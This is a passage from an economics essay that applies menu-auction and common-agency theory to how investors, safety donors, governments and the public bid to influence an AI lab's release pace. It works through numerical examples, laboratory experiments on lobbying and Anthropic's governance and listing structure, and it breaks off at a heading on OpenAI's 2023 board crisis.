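| Racing is worth 5 to the investor, and holding 4 to the donor | Measured | 0 | 0 | 0 |

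The investor gains nothing when racing becomes worth 12 to it. It still pays 3 and keeps 4, while the donor has to pay 2 more to keep the lab from racing. Bernheim and Whinston concluded more generally that, as long as the lab's choice stays the same, wanting your favourite action more does not give you more bargaining power and only hurts the other side. The party that likes the outcome most does not necessarily do best either. With racing at its earlier value, if measured were worth 6 to the investor and 7 to the donor, instead of 7 and 6, they would still keep 4 and 3, and only the payments would change, to 2 and 4.

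A lab that would enjoy racing gets an extra 1, and the donor pays all of it. This suggests that a lab seeking safety funding has a reason to appear more eager to race than it is, although the model doesn't cover bluffing.

The row without a measured option is more worrying, because the lab's income rises from 6 to 9 even though the joint surplus falls from 13 to 10 and the two principals together keep only 1 instead of 7. The menu auction model takes the list of actions as given. But by these figures, a lab that could shape the list would profit from removing the measured option, perhaps by persuading its backers that proper testing would take so long that the lab might as well not release the model.

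In the last row, both principals like measured best, so they have no reason to bid against each other and the lab receives nothing. The opposite extreme is what Bernheim and Whinston call pure division, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and the agent takes the entire surplus. If two cloud companies competed for a lab's fixed workload and earned the same profit on every hour of computing, each would end up offering the lab all of that profit.

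Known deals look closer to these two extremes than to the original example. Amazon and Google both benefit when Anthropic grows, but they compete over whose chips it uses. No backer is known to have offered it money to slow down. So if the theory applies, Anthropic earns its premium mostly from rivalry over where it buys computing power, and very little from disagreement about its pace. Its cheap sale of shares to Google in April 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that it extracts everything, although nobody could have been sure then how far the price would rise.

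For the principals, the contest is partly a waste of money. The investor and the donor pay 6 to a lab that would have been willing to follow the measured schedule for nothing. Dixit and colleagues found the extreme version of this in a model where lobbies compete for transfers from a government. The lobbies face a prisoners' dilemma because each has to bid if the others do, and the government captures all the gains. They would all sign an agreement not to lobby for transfers if they could enforce it.

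### More than two principals

The same reasoning extends to any number of principals. Write V(K) for the largest surplus that a group of principals K could produce with the lab if nobody else existed. In a truthful equilibrium, the members of any group J together keep no more than

V(everyone) − V(everyone outside J).

A group of principals can keep at most what its presence adds. If it tried to keep more, the lab and the remaining principals would do better without it. Bernheim and Whinston showed that the possible outcomes are those that respect this limit for every group and in which no principal could keep more unless another kept less. Such outcomes lie in what game theorists call the core, meaning that no set of participants could do better by breaking away.

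The limits have more to do in the example that opened the subject, with four principals choosing among fast, measured and slow. The joint surplus there was 18, from the measured schedule. Without the investor and the cloud partner, the government, the donor and the lab could produce 9 by going slow (6 + 4 − 1). So the investor and the cloud partner keep at most 18 − 9 = 9 between them. Without the government and the donor, the others could produce 13 by going fast, which leaves those two with at most 5. Both limits bind, so the four principals keep 14 and the lab gets 4 after covering its costs. One set of truthful offers that produces this result is:

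| | Fast | Measured | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor offers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloud partner offers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Government offers | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety donor offers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lab's cost | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lab keeps | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The theory determines how much each camp pays in total, but not how its members divide the payment. The investor could keep anything from 4 to 7, with the cloud partner keeping the rest of their combined 9. Parties on the same side can therefore disagree over who pays, even when everyone agrees on what the lab will do.

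Now suppose the government and the donor make no offers. The investor and the cloud partner both want speed, and the lab goes fast. The two pay it a total of 2, which only covers the extra cost of going fast, so the lab is no better off than if nobody had approached it. Martimort and Stole reach the same result in their paper on public goods, for two principals who both want more of the same thing. The principals extract all of the agent's gain, and each keeps at least what it could have kept as the only principal and at most what it adds to the total. For the investor here, that means between 8 and 10. In *Conflict and cooperation*, Laussel and Le Breton (2001) focused on the agent's share and assumed full information to isolate the effect of competition.

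In this example, making the lab race takes 2 units, or $200 million, when nobody objects. When the government and the donor also bid, the investor and the cloud partner pay 3 units and don't get a race. The size of a payment is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it bought. A backer that pays very little may be getting what it wants because nobody is bidding against it.

### What the result assumes

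The efficiency result assumes that the principals know one another's values and the lab's costs. Suppose the investor misjudges the donor and tries to keep 5 instead of 4. Its offers become 0, 2 and 5, the donor's remain 6, 3 and 0, and the lab holds because that now pays it most. The investor gets nothing, and the joint surplus drops from 13 to 9. Bernheim and Whinston defended the assumption for construction contracts, where rival builders usually have a good idea of each other's costs. It is much less plausible for a donor whose payoff depends on the probability of a catastrophe, about which even experts disagree widely. Martimort and Stole showed in 2025 that if the lab also knows its own costs better than its principals do, each principal distorts its offer to pay less (see "Private information, secret terms and staged funding").

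Principals must also be able to see what the lab does and make binding promises to pay for it. The promises are easier, since either party can go to court over a commitment such as Amazon's to OpenAI. But no known investment terms specify how long a lab must test a model, and if they did, somebody would have to check whether the testing was any good (see "Unobserved effort and safety work that is hard to measure"). Imai and colleagues report a related doubt about lobbying, that contributions may buy access to politicians rather than policies. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat and no safety condition, looks more like a purchase of access.

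The model assumes that every principal can pay whatever its schedule promises. The donor in the two-party example expects to pay 3, but it must be able to pay 6, or $600 million, in case the lab holds. That is 15 times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call for technical safety research. A donor that can't fund its schedule will lose influence to an investor that can (see "Unequal means of payment, limited budgets and people left out").

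The model's assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone matters less. Dixit and colleagues proved that the outcome is still efficient without it, meaning that nobody in the group could do better unless somebody else did worse. Without the assumption, however, the lab's choice depends on who ends up with the money, so we can no longer work out the action first and the payments afterwards.

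Real deals clearly depart from another standard assumption, that each principal cares only about its own payments. Anthropic can spend some of Amazon's money on Google's chips, and some of Google's money on Amazon's. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (Boultzis, 2020) explains how such spillovers can create a prisoners' dilemma, but shows that truthful equilibria remain efficient under certain conditions. One condition is that, for a given action, no change in the payments alone could make the agent and all the principals better off. Amazon and Google would violate it only if at least one of them earned more than a dollar from each dollar the other put in. That seems very unlikely, so this particular spillover probably would not make the outcome inefficient.

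The model also has only one lab. The donor values holding at 9 because it expects the world to be safer if the lab waits, but that may not happen if a competitor releases a similar AI model in the meantime (see "Rival labs and backers that invest in more than one").

Finally, the efficient action is best for society only if everyone the decision affects is among the bidders. Harm to anyone else doesn't change the offers, so a lab that cares only about money will ignore it.

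## Inefficient equilibria and which outcome people actually reach

A menu auction can also end in an outcome that is bad for all the bidders. Bernheim and Whinston showed this with the sale of an object that comes in two pieces, by a seller who cares only about money. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and the pair at 8. Bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. The best split gives A the first piece and B the second, for a total value of 12. Four of the six equilibria listed in the paper do not produce this split.

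| | A offers for first / second / both | B offers for first / second / both | Result | Total value | A keeps | B keeps | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 7 | A gets both | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| (b) | 0 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 0 / 6 | A second, B first | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (c) | 2 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 2 / 6 | A second, B first | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (d) | 0 / 2 / 5 | 3 / 0 / 5 | A second, B first | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
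| (e) | 5 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 7 | A first, B second | 12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| (f) | 1 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 | A first, B second | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In (a), A might prefer to buy only the first piece, but it would have to beat B's offer of 7 for the pair, and the piece is worth only 6 to A. If B also offered 3 for the second piece, A could win the first for 4 and gain 2 instead of 1. B has the same problem in reverse. Each bids only for the pair because the other does, and neither makes what Bernheim and Whinston call a "serious" offer for a single piece.

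The seller can choose the wrong split even when both bidders name a price for every option, as in (c). Their offers for the best split add up to 4, while the wrong split brings the seller 6. To win the first piece, A would have to raise its offer from 2 to 4, but it would gain nothing because it would still keep 2.

Only (f) is truthful. The bidders also reach the best split in (e), but A pays 5 there for a piece that costs it 1 in (f). The seller has no reason to help the bidders find (f), since the seller earns more in all the others.

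### How the investor and the donor end up with a race

The investor and the donor from the two-party example can get stuck in the same way. Racing is worth 10 to the investor, the measured schedule 7 and holding 0, while the donor values them at 0, 6 and 9. Suppose the investor offers 9 only for racing and the donor offers 9 only for holding. The lab can earn 9 either way, and it races. The joint surplus is 10, whereas the measured schedule would have produced 13.

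The table checks whether either party could do better by changing its own offers.

| Who changes | To get | It must pay at least | It would keep at most | It keeps now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Measured | 9 | −2 | 1 |
| Investor | Hold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Donor | Measured | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| Donor | Hold | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The investor can't offer less than 9 for the race either, because the lab would then hold. So this is an equilibrium, and neither party has made a mistake. Together the two parties value the measured schedule at 13, which is enough to outbid 9, but a party that bid for that schedule alone would have to pay the whole 9.

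With truthful offers, the investor would keep 4 instead of 1 and the donor 3 instead of nothing. The lab would get 6 instead of 9. A lab that cares only about money therefore has no reason to tell its backers that they are missing a compromise.

The larger example with four principals has a similar equilibrium. Suppose the investor and the cloud partner together offer 12 for the fast schedule, the government offers 6 and the donor 4 for the slow schedule, and nobody offers anything for the measured schedule. The lab chooses the fast schedule and keeps 9 after its costs, and the joint surplus drops from 18 to 13.

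A small change in the offers could break the deadlock. If the donor in the two-party example added an offer of 4 for the measured schedule, the investor could get that schedule for 5 and keep 2. Even a small chance that the donor had done this would make it worthwhile for the investor to add an offer of slightly more than 5, because the investor pays nothing for an offer that the lab doesn't take up.

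Bernheim and Whinston considered whether uncertainty of this kind would eliminate the inefficient equilibria, but they found the idea hard to formalize. The inefficient equilibria can pass a standard test called trembling-hand perfection, which requires that a strategy still make sense when rivals occasionally make mistakes. They can also survive when bidders don't know one another's values, as long as each expects the others to ignore the same option. If everyone in an industry treats a project as indivisible, a newcomer who knows it can be divided may still have to bid for all of it.

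### What non-binding talks can achieve

Bernheim and Whinston thought that principals might settle on truthful offers because these are simple. Their stronger argument applies when the principals can talk to one another but can't make binding agreements, so an agreement lasts only if its members want to keep it. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of principals can make a lasting agreement that leaves its members better off.

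With two principals, an equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other equilibrium is better for one of them and at least as good for the other. The race is not coalition-proof because the investor and the donor both do better in the truthful equilibrium, where neither gains by going back alone. They would like some other deals even more, such as offering the lab a cent each for the measured schedule and nothing for anything else. That deal would not last, because the investor could then buy a race for three cents.

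The truthful equilibrium gives the investor 4 and the donor 3, the most either can get in any equilibrium. The investor must pay at least as much as the donor loses by not getting its favourite action, or the donor would buy that action instead. The donor loses 9 from a race and 3 from the measured schedule, so the investor can keep at most 10 − 9 = 1 from a race and 7 − 3 = 4 from measured. By the same reasoning, the donor can keep at most 0 from a race and 3 from measured. Holding can't be an equilibrium outcome, because the donor would have to pay 10 for something worth 9 to it.

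Bernheim and Whinston's Theorem 3 extends the result to any number of principals, using induction on the size of the group. Every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium leads to an efficient action and gives the same net payoffs as some truthful equilibrium. The two equilibria can still differ in what the principals offer for actions the lab doesn't take.

When there are three or more principals, some of them can make a deal without the rest. In an example from the paper, action P is worth 10 to each of three bidders. Action Q is worth 16 to A, 13 to B and nothing to C, while R is worth 13 to C and nothing to the others. In one inefficient equilibrium, B pays 13 for Q and A gets its 16 for free. A would refuse to move to a truthful equilibrium, where it could keep at most 10. But B and C can get P without A's help if each offers 3 for P and 6 for its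 own favourite. Each then keeps 7, where before it kept nothing. An investor that benefits from a race another backer pays for could lose that benefit in the same way.

Principals may not be able to talk to each other. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) noted that state and federal agencies are notorious for failing to coordinate, and that the law forbids explicit cooperation between firms in the same industry that hire the same agent. An investor and a safety donor are not competitors, so they probably have more freedom to talk than two cloud companies (see "Rival labs and backers that invest in more than one").

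If the parties can't talk, one of them could publish its offers first. Prat and Rustichini study principals who make offers one after another in *Sequential Common Agency*. Suppose the donor announced 6 for holding and slightly more than 3 for the measured schedule. The investor could keep 4 by buying a race, or slightly more than 4 by buying the measured schedule, so it would buy the measured schedule. The donor would keep almost 3, about as much as in the truthful equilibrium. This works only if the investor believes the announcement and can still change its own offer.

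### Offers for a single action

*Common Agency and Computational Complexity* (Kirchsteiger and Prat, 1999) identified a different class of equilibria, called natural equilibria, in which each principal makes a positive offer for at most one action. The paper showed that a natural equilibrium always exists and takes much less computation to find than a truthful one.

It is hard for a principal using a truthful schedule to choose how much to keep, because the right amount depends on how much surplus the lab could produce with different groups of principals. Four principals can form 15 groups, and ten can form 1,023. But with two principals the calculation takes a minute, and Boultzis gives general conditions under which truthful equilibria are easy to calculate.

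The race that costs the investor 9 is a natural equilibrium, and every other natural equilibrium of the two-party example also ends in a race. In each, the investor and the donor offer the same amount, between 9 and 10, for their favourite actions. The lab races because racing is worth more to the investor than holding is to the donor. If holding were worth 11 to the donor, single-action offers would lead the lab to hold instead, even though the measured schedule would still have a higher joint surplus. Single-action offers therefore favour the extreme action whose backer values it most.

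### What people did in the laboratory

Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001), in *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, reported an experiment on a common agency game in which the truthful and natural equilibria lead to different choices. People made the choice predicted by the natural equilibrium in 65% of matches and the one predicted by the truthful equilibrium in less than 5%. Neither equilibrium predicted the choice in at least 30% of matches. One game can't establish how often people miss the efficient choice in general, but this result counts heavily against the truthful equilibrium, on which most applications of the theory rely.

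Later experiments have mostly asked other questions. In *Horizontal and Vertical Conflict*, Galiani, Long and colleagues (2016) had university students play a lobbying game with two principals and one agent. The principals offered payments for each of three policies, and the experimenters varied how unequal the principals' incomes were, which changed how much they disagreed about policy. Truthful and natural equilibria both predict that the agent earns more when the principals disagree more, so the experiment did not test one against the other.

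The agent's income rose by only 0.22 points between the most equal and the most unequal versions of the game, compared with a predicted 1.33, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for the students' characteristics. Principals who had nothing to disagree about should have paid nothing, but they paid 0.56 points on average.

Galiani and colleagues suspected that some students found the game too complicated. Among students who answered every question correctly in a quiz on the rules, the increase was about 0.44 points, closer to the prediction but still only a third of it. In a survey of the field, *Static Common Agency And Political Influence*, Mallard (2014) also lists the model's behavioural demands among its weaknesses.

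*Games played through agents in the laboratory* (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2020) found more support for the theory. The experiment tested a related model with several agents, and computers played the agents so that only the principals could make mistakes. The theory predicted the chosen actions remarkably well, although the principals' offers differed systematically from the equilibrium ones. A model in which people choose better options more often, but don't always choose the best, can explain these differences. However, the pure-strategy equilibria of the game tested are efficient, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when an inefficient equilibrium is also available.

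### Are large investors any different?

Results from students who have just learned the rules may not apply to an investor like Amazon. Grüner, Hirschauer and Mußhoff (2016), in *The Potential of Different Experimental Designs for Policy Impact Assessment*, warn that laboratory results often carry over poorly to the outside world because the laboratory is so artificial. A company about to invest billions can pay bankers and lawyers to work out a full offer schedule, negotiate over several rounds and learn what the other parties want. Unlike the students, it probably wouldn't pay much for something the AI lab was going to do anyway.

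Better advice does less to prevent the inefficient race, because neither party has miscalculated. A good adviser would tell the investor that offering 9 for a race is its best response to the donor's offers. To help more, the adviser would have to suggest that the investor talk to the donor.

Companies with advisers also like simple contracts. *Complexity as a Contract Design Factor* (Kalkancı, Chen and Erhun, 2014) observes that businesses commonly prefer a single price, or a quantity discount with only a few steps, even though more complex contracts do better in theory. Some known offers to labs are also simple, such as Google's all-or-nothing revenue condition for Anthropic. Investors may therefore share the students' preference for simple offers, even if they don't make the same arithmetic mistakes.

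A simple condition can still cover several actions. Suppose the investor pays 6 if revenue reaches a level that both the measured schedule and a race would achieve. The lab is then indifferent between the two, and the donor can get it to choose the measured schedule with a token payment. This kind of offer leaves much more room for compromise than one that pays only for a race.

### Putting a price on the compromise

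For a real lab, the compromise might be a three-month delay for outside testing, or a release restricted to vetted customers. The theory suggests that a lab will often pass over such an option unless principals on both sides offer something for it. In the two-party example, the donor is willing to pay 9 for a hold that it doesn't get, although 3 for the measured schedule would have been enough if the investor had also offered 3.

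The two sides also have to bid for the same compromise. If the donor offers 3 for a three-month delay and the investor offers 3 for a restricted release, the lab can't collect both payments unless it does both. So the principals may need to discuss what the options are before they can usefully discuss how much to offer. A government could help by defining a standard version of each option for investors and donors to use in their offers.

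A government can also make compromise more likely without bidding for it. Suppose it fines the lab 5 for racing, while the investor and the donor still bid for only one action each. To get a race, the investor would now have to cover the fine as well, so a race would be worth only 5 to it instead of 10. The measured schedule is still worth 7, so the investor bids for that. The donor still bids for a hold, but the investor outbids it, and the lab chooses the measured schedule. Any fine above 3 is enough, because the investor values a race 3 more than the measured schedule. If the lab had an even chance of escaping the fine, the fine would have to exceed 6.

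## Unequal means of payment, limited budgets and people left out

In the two-party example, a dollar from the investor influences the lab as much as a dollar from the donor, and both parties can pay whatever they promise. Either assumption may fail for a real lab, and dropping them mostly hurts the donor.

### When one party's dollar counts for more

Suppose each dollar that principal i spends is worth αᵢ dollars to the lab. A cloud partner might pay in chips that the lab can't get anywhere else, which would put its αᵢ above 1. A grant that takes months of paperwork might have an αᵢ below 1. The lab now adds up αᵢfᵢ(s) instead of fᵢ(s), and with truthful offers it takes the action that maximises

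Σαᵢgᵢ(s) − d(s).

The proof is the same as for the ordinary menu auction, except that each truthful offer is multiplied by αᵢ before the offers are added.

The lab in the two-party example has no costs of its own, so d(s) drops out. The table keeps the donor's weight at 1 and raises the investor's.

| Investor's weight | Hold | Measured | Race | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 10 | Measured |
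| 1.5 | 9 | 16.5 | 15 | Measured |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 20 | Measured or race |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 30 | Race |

The investor values a race at 3 more than the measured schedule, and the donor has to offset that difference multiplied by the weight the lab puts on the investor's money. This costs the donor 4.5 at a weight of 1.5 and 6 at a weight of 2. The measured schedule is worth 6 to the donor, so above a weight of 2 the donor can't profitably stop the race. At a weight of 3, the investor gets its race for a payment of 3, which is worth 9 to the lab.

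The donor might then do better to pay the investor instead of the lab. Suppose the donor promises the investor 4 if the lab takes the measured schedule. That schedule is now worth 11 to the investor and a race is still worth 10, so the investor uses its powerful means of payment to get the lab to take the measured schedule. The donor keeps 2 instead of nothing. A donor with little influence over a lab could try this with a cloud partner, for example by paying part of the cost of chips reserved for safety testing.

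How much a party would pay depends on both how much it cares about the outcome and how much it minds giving up money. Dixit and colleagues write a principal's payoff as ωᵢ(a) − κᵢcᵢ, where ωᵢ(a) is what it gets from action a, cᵢ is its payment and κᵢ is how much it minds giving up a dollar. In a truthful equilibrium, ωᵢ has a weight of 1/κᵢ. If a billionaire and a pensioner dread a race equally, the billionaire's dread counts for more because the billionaire minds giving up a dollar less and would pay more to prevent the race. The gross payoffs in this example are in dollars, so they already include that advantage before any αᵢ is applied.

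### How much weight computing power carries

For computing power to have a weight above 2, the lab has to value an hour of it at more than twice what the supplier gives up by providing it. A supplier that could sell the same hour to another lab gives up that lab's price, which is also high when chips are scarce. So even in a general shortage, this lab has to need the chips much more than the next customer does, or the supplier has to be selling below the market price. Either could happen for a few months while new data centres are being built, but it is harder to see how either could last for years.

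Anthropic's finances suggest that chips are now worth more to it than cash. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A billion dollars' worth of chips delivered early would probably change its plans more than another billion in cash. But its cash is less plentiful than it looks. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A weight somewhat above 1 seems plausible, but a weight above 2 would need better evidence.

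Governments may be able to offer the strongest incentives, since a permission such as an export licence costs them very little to issue. If a government attached safety conditions to such a permission, it could outbid an investor without spending much. It could equally use the permission to encourage the developer to move faster.

### A donor with a limited budget

Suppose the two weights are equal again, but the donor can't pay more than a fixed amount for any action. The table shows the result when both parties make truthful offers up to that limit.

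| Most the donor can pay | Lab's choice | Donor pays | Investor pays | Lab receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | Measured | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Measured | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | Measured | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Race | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the donor's budget from 6 to as little as 3 doesn't hurt the donor. The donor can no longer make a full offer for holding, so the investor has less to outbid and the lab receives less. But the donor still pays 3 for the measured schedule and keeps 3.

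If the donor's budget is below 3, racing is the only possible equilibrium outcome. The investor can always get a race by matching the donor's highest offer, which costs it less than 3 and leaves it with more than 7. The measured schedule would leave it with at most 7, even if it paid nothing, so the investor won't accept anything but a race. If the donor's budget is exactly 3, the lab might race or follow the measured schedule.

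Ties create a technical problem here. Suppose the donor's limit is 2, it offers 2 for the measured schedule, the investor offers 2 for a race, and the lab is indifferent between them. Normally the losing side could offer slightly more, but the donor has reached its limit. The definition of equilibrium in Dixit and colleagues' paper lets each principal assume that the lab will settle a tie in its favour. The donor would then expect to get the measured schedule for 2, so the race isn't an equilibrium, and neither is any other outcome. Ko (2012), in *Theory of Menu Auction and Applications*, found this gap and repaired it by assuming that a principal at its spending limit can't count on winning a tie. With that change, a truthful equilibrium always exists, though it may be inefficient. It is also coalition-proof, so talking to the investor wouldn't help the donor unless the donor also found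 more money.

The race wastes 3 units of joint surplus. The donor values the measured schedule at 6, so it would gain from borrowing 3 to pay for it. But helping to prevent a catastrophe brings the donor no income with which to repay a lender, whereas an investor can borrow against the revenue from a faster model. This asymmetry would remain even if both cared equally about what the lab did.

The donor's threshold of 3 comes from the investor's stake in speed, which may be very large for a leading lab. If a three-month delay cost a lab's backers only a tenth of what Anthropic took in per quarter in early 2026, a donor would need about $800 million to offset the loss. Donors could pool their money, or a fine for racing could reduce the amount needed. In the example, a fine of 2 would lower it from 3 to 1.

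### The public makes no offer

The lab's choice also affects the public. Suppose the public loses nothing if the lab holds, 5 if the lab follows the measured schedule and 20 if it races.

| | Hold | Measured | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor and donor | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Public | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| Everyone | 9 | 8 | −10 |

Holding is now best for society, by 9 to 8, but the lab still chooses the measured schedule because the public's losses don't change any offer.

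A loss of 5 is $500 million, or about $1.50 per person in a country of 330 million. Hardly anyone would join a campaign over that amount, and each person would rather someone else did the work. Dixit and colleagues assume that some groups overcome this problem and others don't, so their theory can't predict who will bid.

Suppose a government bids on the public's behalf but counts only part of the public's losses. It would have to count more than four-fifths of them before the lab held, but a much smaller share is enough to prevent a race. If the investor's weight is 3, so that the lab would otherwise race, the lab returns to the measured schedule once the government counts more than a fifth of the losses. Weak representation can therefore prevent the worst outcome even when it is too weak to bring about the best one, provided the government can afford its offers.

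### Protection for Sale

The standard model of organised and unorganised interests is Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale*, in which politicians who also care about general welfare sell tariffs to the industries that have lobbies. Ederington and Minier (2008), in *Reconsidering the empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model of endogenous protection*, set out the resulting tariff formula. With the share of the population in lobbies written as p, it is

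τ / (1 + τ) = [(I − p) / (a + p)] × (z / e).

Here τ is the tariff on an industry's product, and I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't. The weight a is how much the government values a dollar of general welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. The ratio z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. A large industry gains more from protection, and a tariff does less damage if imports are small and don't respond much to price.

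Suppose half the population belongs to a lobby, a is 4, z is 4 and e is 2. An organised industry then gets a tariff of about 29%, while an otherwise identical industry without a lobby gets one of about −18%, which subsidises its foreign competitors. If a were 50, the organised industry's tariff would be about 2%. If every industry had a lobby and everyone belonged to one, all tariffs would be zero, because the lobbies' demands would cancel out.

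The formula comes from the truthful equilibrium, in which a dollar of welfare counts as 1 + a if it goes to a lobby member and a if it goes to anyone else. The same rule can describe a lab that cares about everyone affected by its choice. In the two-party example with a public, such a lab would score holding at 9 + 9a, measured at 13 + 8a and racing at 10 − 10a, and choose the option with the highest score. It would hold only if a were above 4, meaning that it valued a dollar of general welfare more than four times as much as a dollar of income.

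Estimates for the US government are far above 4. The published version of Goldberg and Maggi's study puts the weight on welfare at about 0.98 and the weight on contributions at 0.02, so a is about 49. The 95% confidence interval for the welfare weight runs from 0.97 to 0.99, which corresponds to an interval for a of about 32 to 99. Even so, Goldberg and Maggi could reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare. A lab whose a is in that range would choose to hold.

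These numbers probably don't measure how much a government cares about public welfare. Ederington and Minier point out that every manufacturing industry in the data gave money to politicians, so all of them would count as organised if the model were taken literally. Researchers have had to decide which contributions were meant to influence trade policy. The model predicts negative protection for the industries they classed as unorganised, but those industries had positive protection. Ederington and Minier also show that if the government can subsidise production directly, the model predicts free trade, because a subsidy is a more efficient way to reward a lobby than a tariff.

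The standard test of Grossman and Helpman's account may also be too easy to pass. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) presents a simpler model that generates much the same estimates, so those estimates are only weak evidence for the account.

Low tariffs may also result from lobbies opposing each other, and this explanation matters more for AI. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, argued that American trade protection was low in 2002 because exporters, who wanted access to foreign markets, opposed the industries that wanted protection. They estimated that exporters' welfare counted as much as that of the owners in all the import-competing industries. If they are right, a government can look principled because opposing lobbies offset each other. A cautious lab could look principled for the same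 reason, and it might start racing if whoever had been paying for caution ran out of money.

More recently, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free?*, used thousands of American tariffs from 2017 to infer how much each group counts without assuming any particular political process. They found that favouring some groups over others explained 32% of the variation in tariffs, and that whether a group's industry lobbied explained about a fifth of the variation in how much the group counted. The same method would be hard to apply to a lab, which releases a few major models a year and doesn't publish the choices it rejected.

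### When the lab can play its backers off against each other

Dixit and colleagues extended the theory to parties for whom an extra dollar is worth less the more they already have, so the agent's wealth matters. Suppose a lab's leaders dislike racing, and $100 million would be just enough to make up for it while the lab is short of cash. Once the lab is rich, the same $100 million would mean less to them, and they might want $500 million. By this reasoning, a lab with $131 billion in the bank should be harder to sway with money than a start-up, but only if its leaders dislike racing.

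The extension also explains why a government takes all the gains when lobbies compete for cash transfers. If one lobby stops paying, the government cuts that lobby's transfer by the same amount and gives the money to another lobby, which returns all of it as a larger contribution. The government loses nothing, so no lobby has any bargaining power. Two lobbies are enough for this result, but with only one, the government would have nowhere else to send the money and the lobby would take all the gains.

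The result depends on the government being able to make transfers without waste. If it can only help lobbies through tariffs or subsidies that distort the economy, a lost contributor is hard to replace, so each lobby has some power. All the lobbies might therefore support a rule requiring the government to use inefficient methods.

A lab that could move its computing work between two suppliers at no cost would be in the same position as that government. If the lab had written its software for one supplier's chips, moving would be expensive, and that supplier could keep some of the profit. Cloud partners may therefore gain from making it hard to switch, even when this raises the total cost of computing. How easily the lab can switch affects who gets the money, but it affects the lab's pace only if the suppliers also want different release dates.

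Dixit and colleagues also proved that if the agent gives some weight to everybody's welfare, the outcome is efficient for everybody, including people who make no offer. But a race can still count as efficient, because stopping it would hurt the investor.

### The mission as a cost

A lab's mission is part of its cost d(s). If the leaders of the lab in the two-party example would require compensation of 2 to accept a race, the donor would have to pay only 1 for the measured schedule instead of 3, so a donor with a budget of 1 could still prevent the race. The lab would race only if the investor's weight exceeded about 2.7, instead of 2.

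But a mission can also favour speed. A lab's leaders may believe that they have to stay at the frontier to influence how the industry develops, which makes them less reluctant to race, or even eager to. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down alone. If that reading is right, Anthropic's mission could mean that it needs a larger incentive to be cautious when the race is close.

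The size of d(s) depends on whose preferences determine the lab's decisions. In *What Governments Maximize and Why*, Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga found that some governments care more about general welfare than others do, and looked to their political institutions for an explanation. For a lab, the institutions to examine are its legal form, board and voting shares.

### Who decides at Anthropic

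Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors can pursue a stated public mission and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, alongside shareholders' profits (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This legal form allows the directors to have a high d(s) but doesn't specify how much profit to give up for safety.

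The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make the mission harder to ignore. It holds a special class of shares that let it elect and remove directors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. In the model's terms, money paid to Anthropic has an αᵢ close to zero as far as a trustee's personal gain is concerned. The money may still matter to trustees who think the mission needs funding and chips.

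The structure that Anthropic proposed for its stock market listing in October 2026 gives the most power to its founders. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the Trust would elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will run the company only after enough founders have left.

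People with no financial interest in Anthropic can lose a dispute to people who own a lot of its stock. Outside investors will have very little say through their votes, but they can still influence the company through its share price, which determines how rich the founders and employees are. The founders may well care more about safety than money, and the proposed structure relies on this because the Trust can't guarantee it.

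Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Recent appointments fit that description, including those of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic praised for his background in law, governance and international affairs. Such trustees might be very good at resisting an improper offer but still have trouble judging whether three more months of testing are worth the delay.

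ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits after the listing will test Anthropic's commitment, and notes that the filing leaves the company flexibility. A decision that clearly cost shareholders money, and that no law or customer required, would be useful evidence of that commitment. Without such a decision, outsiders can't tell whether d(s) is high or whether no offer has been large enough to overcome it.

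### OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023

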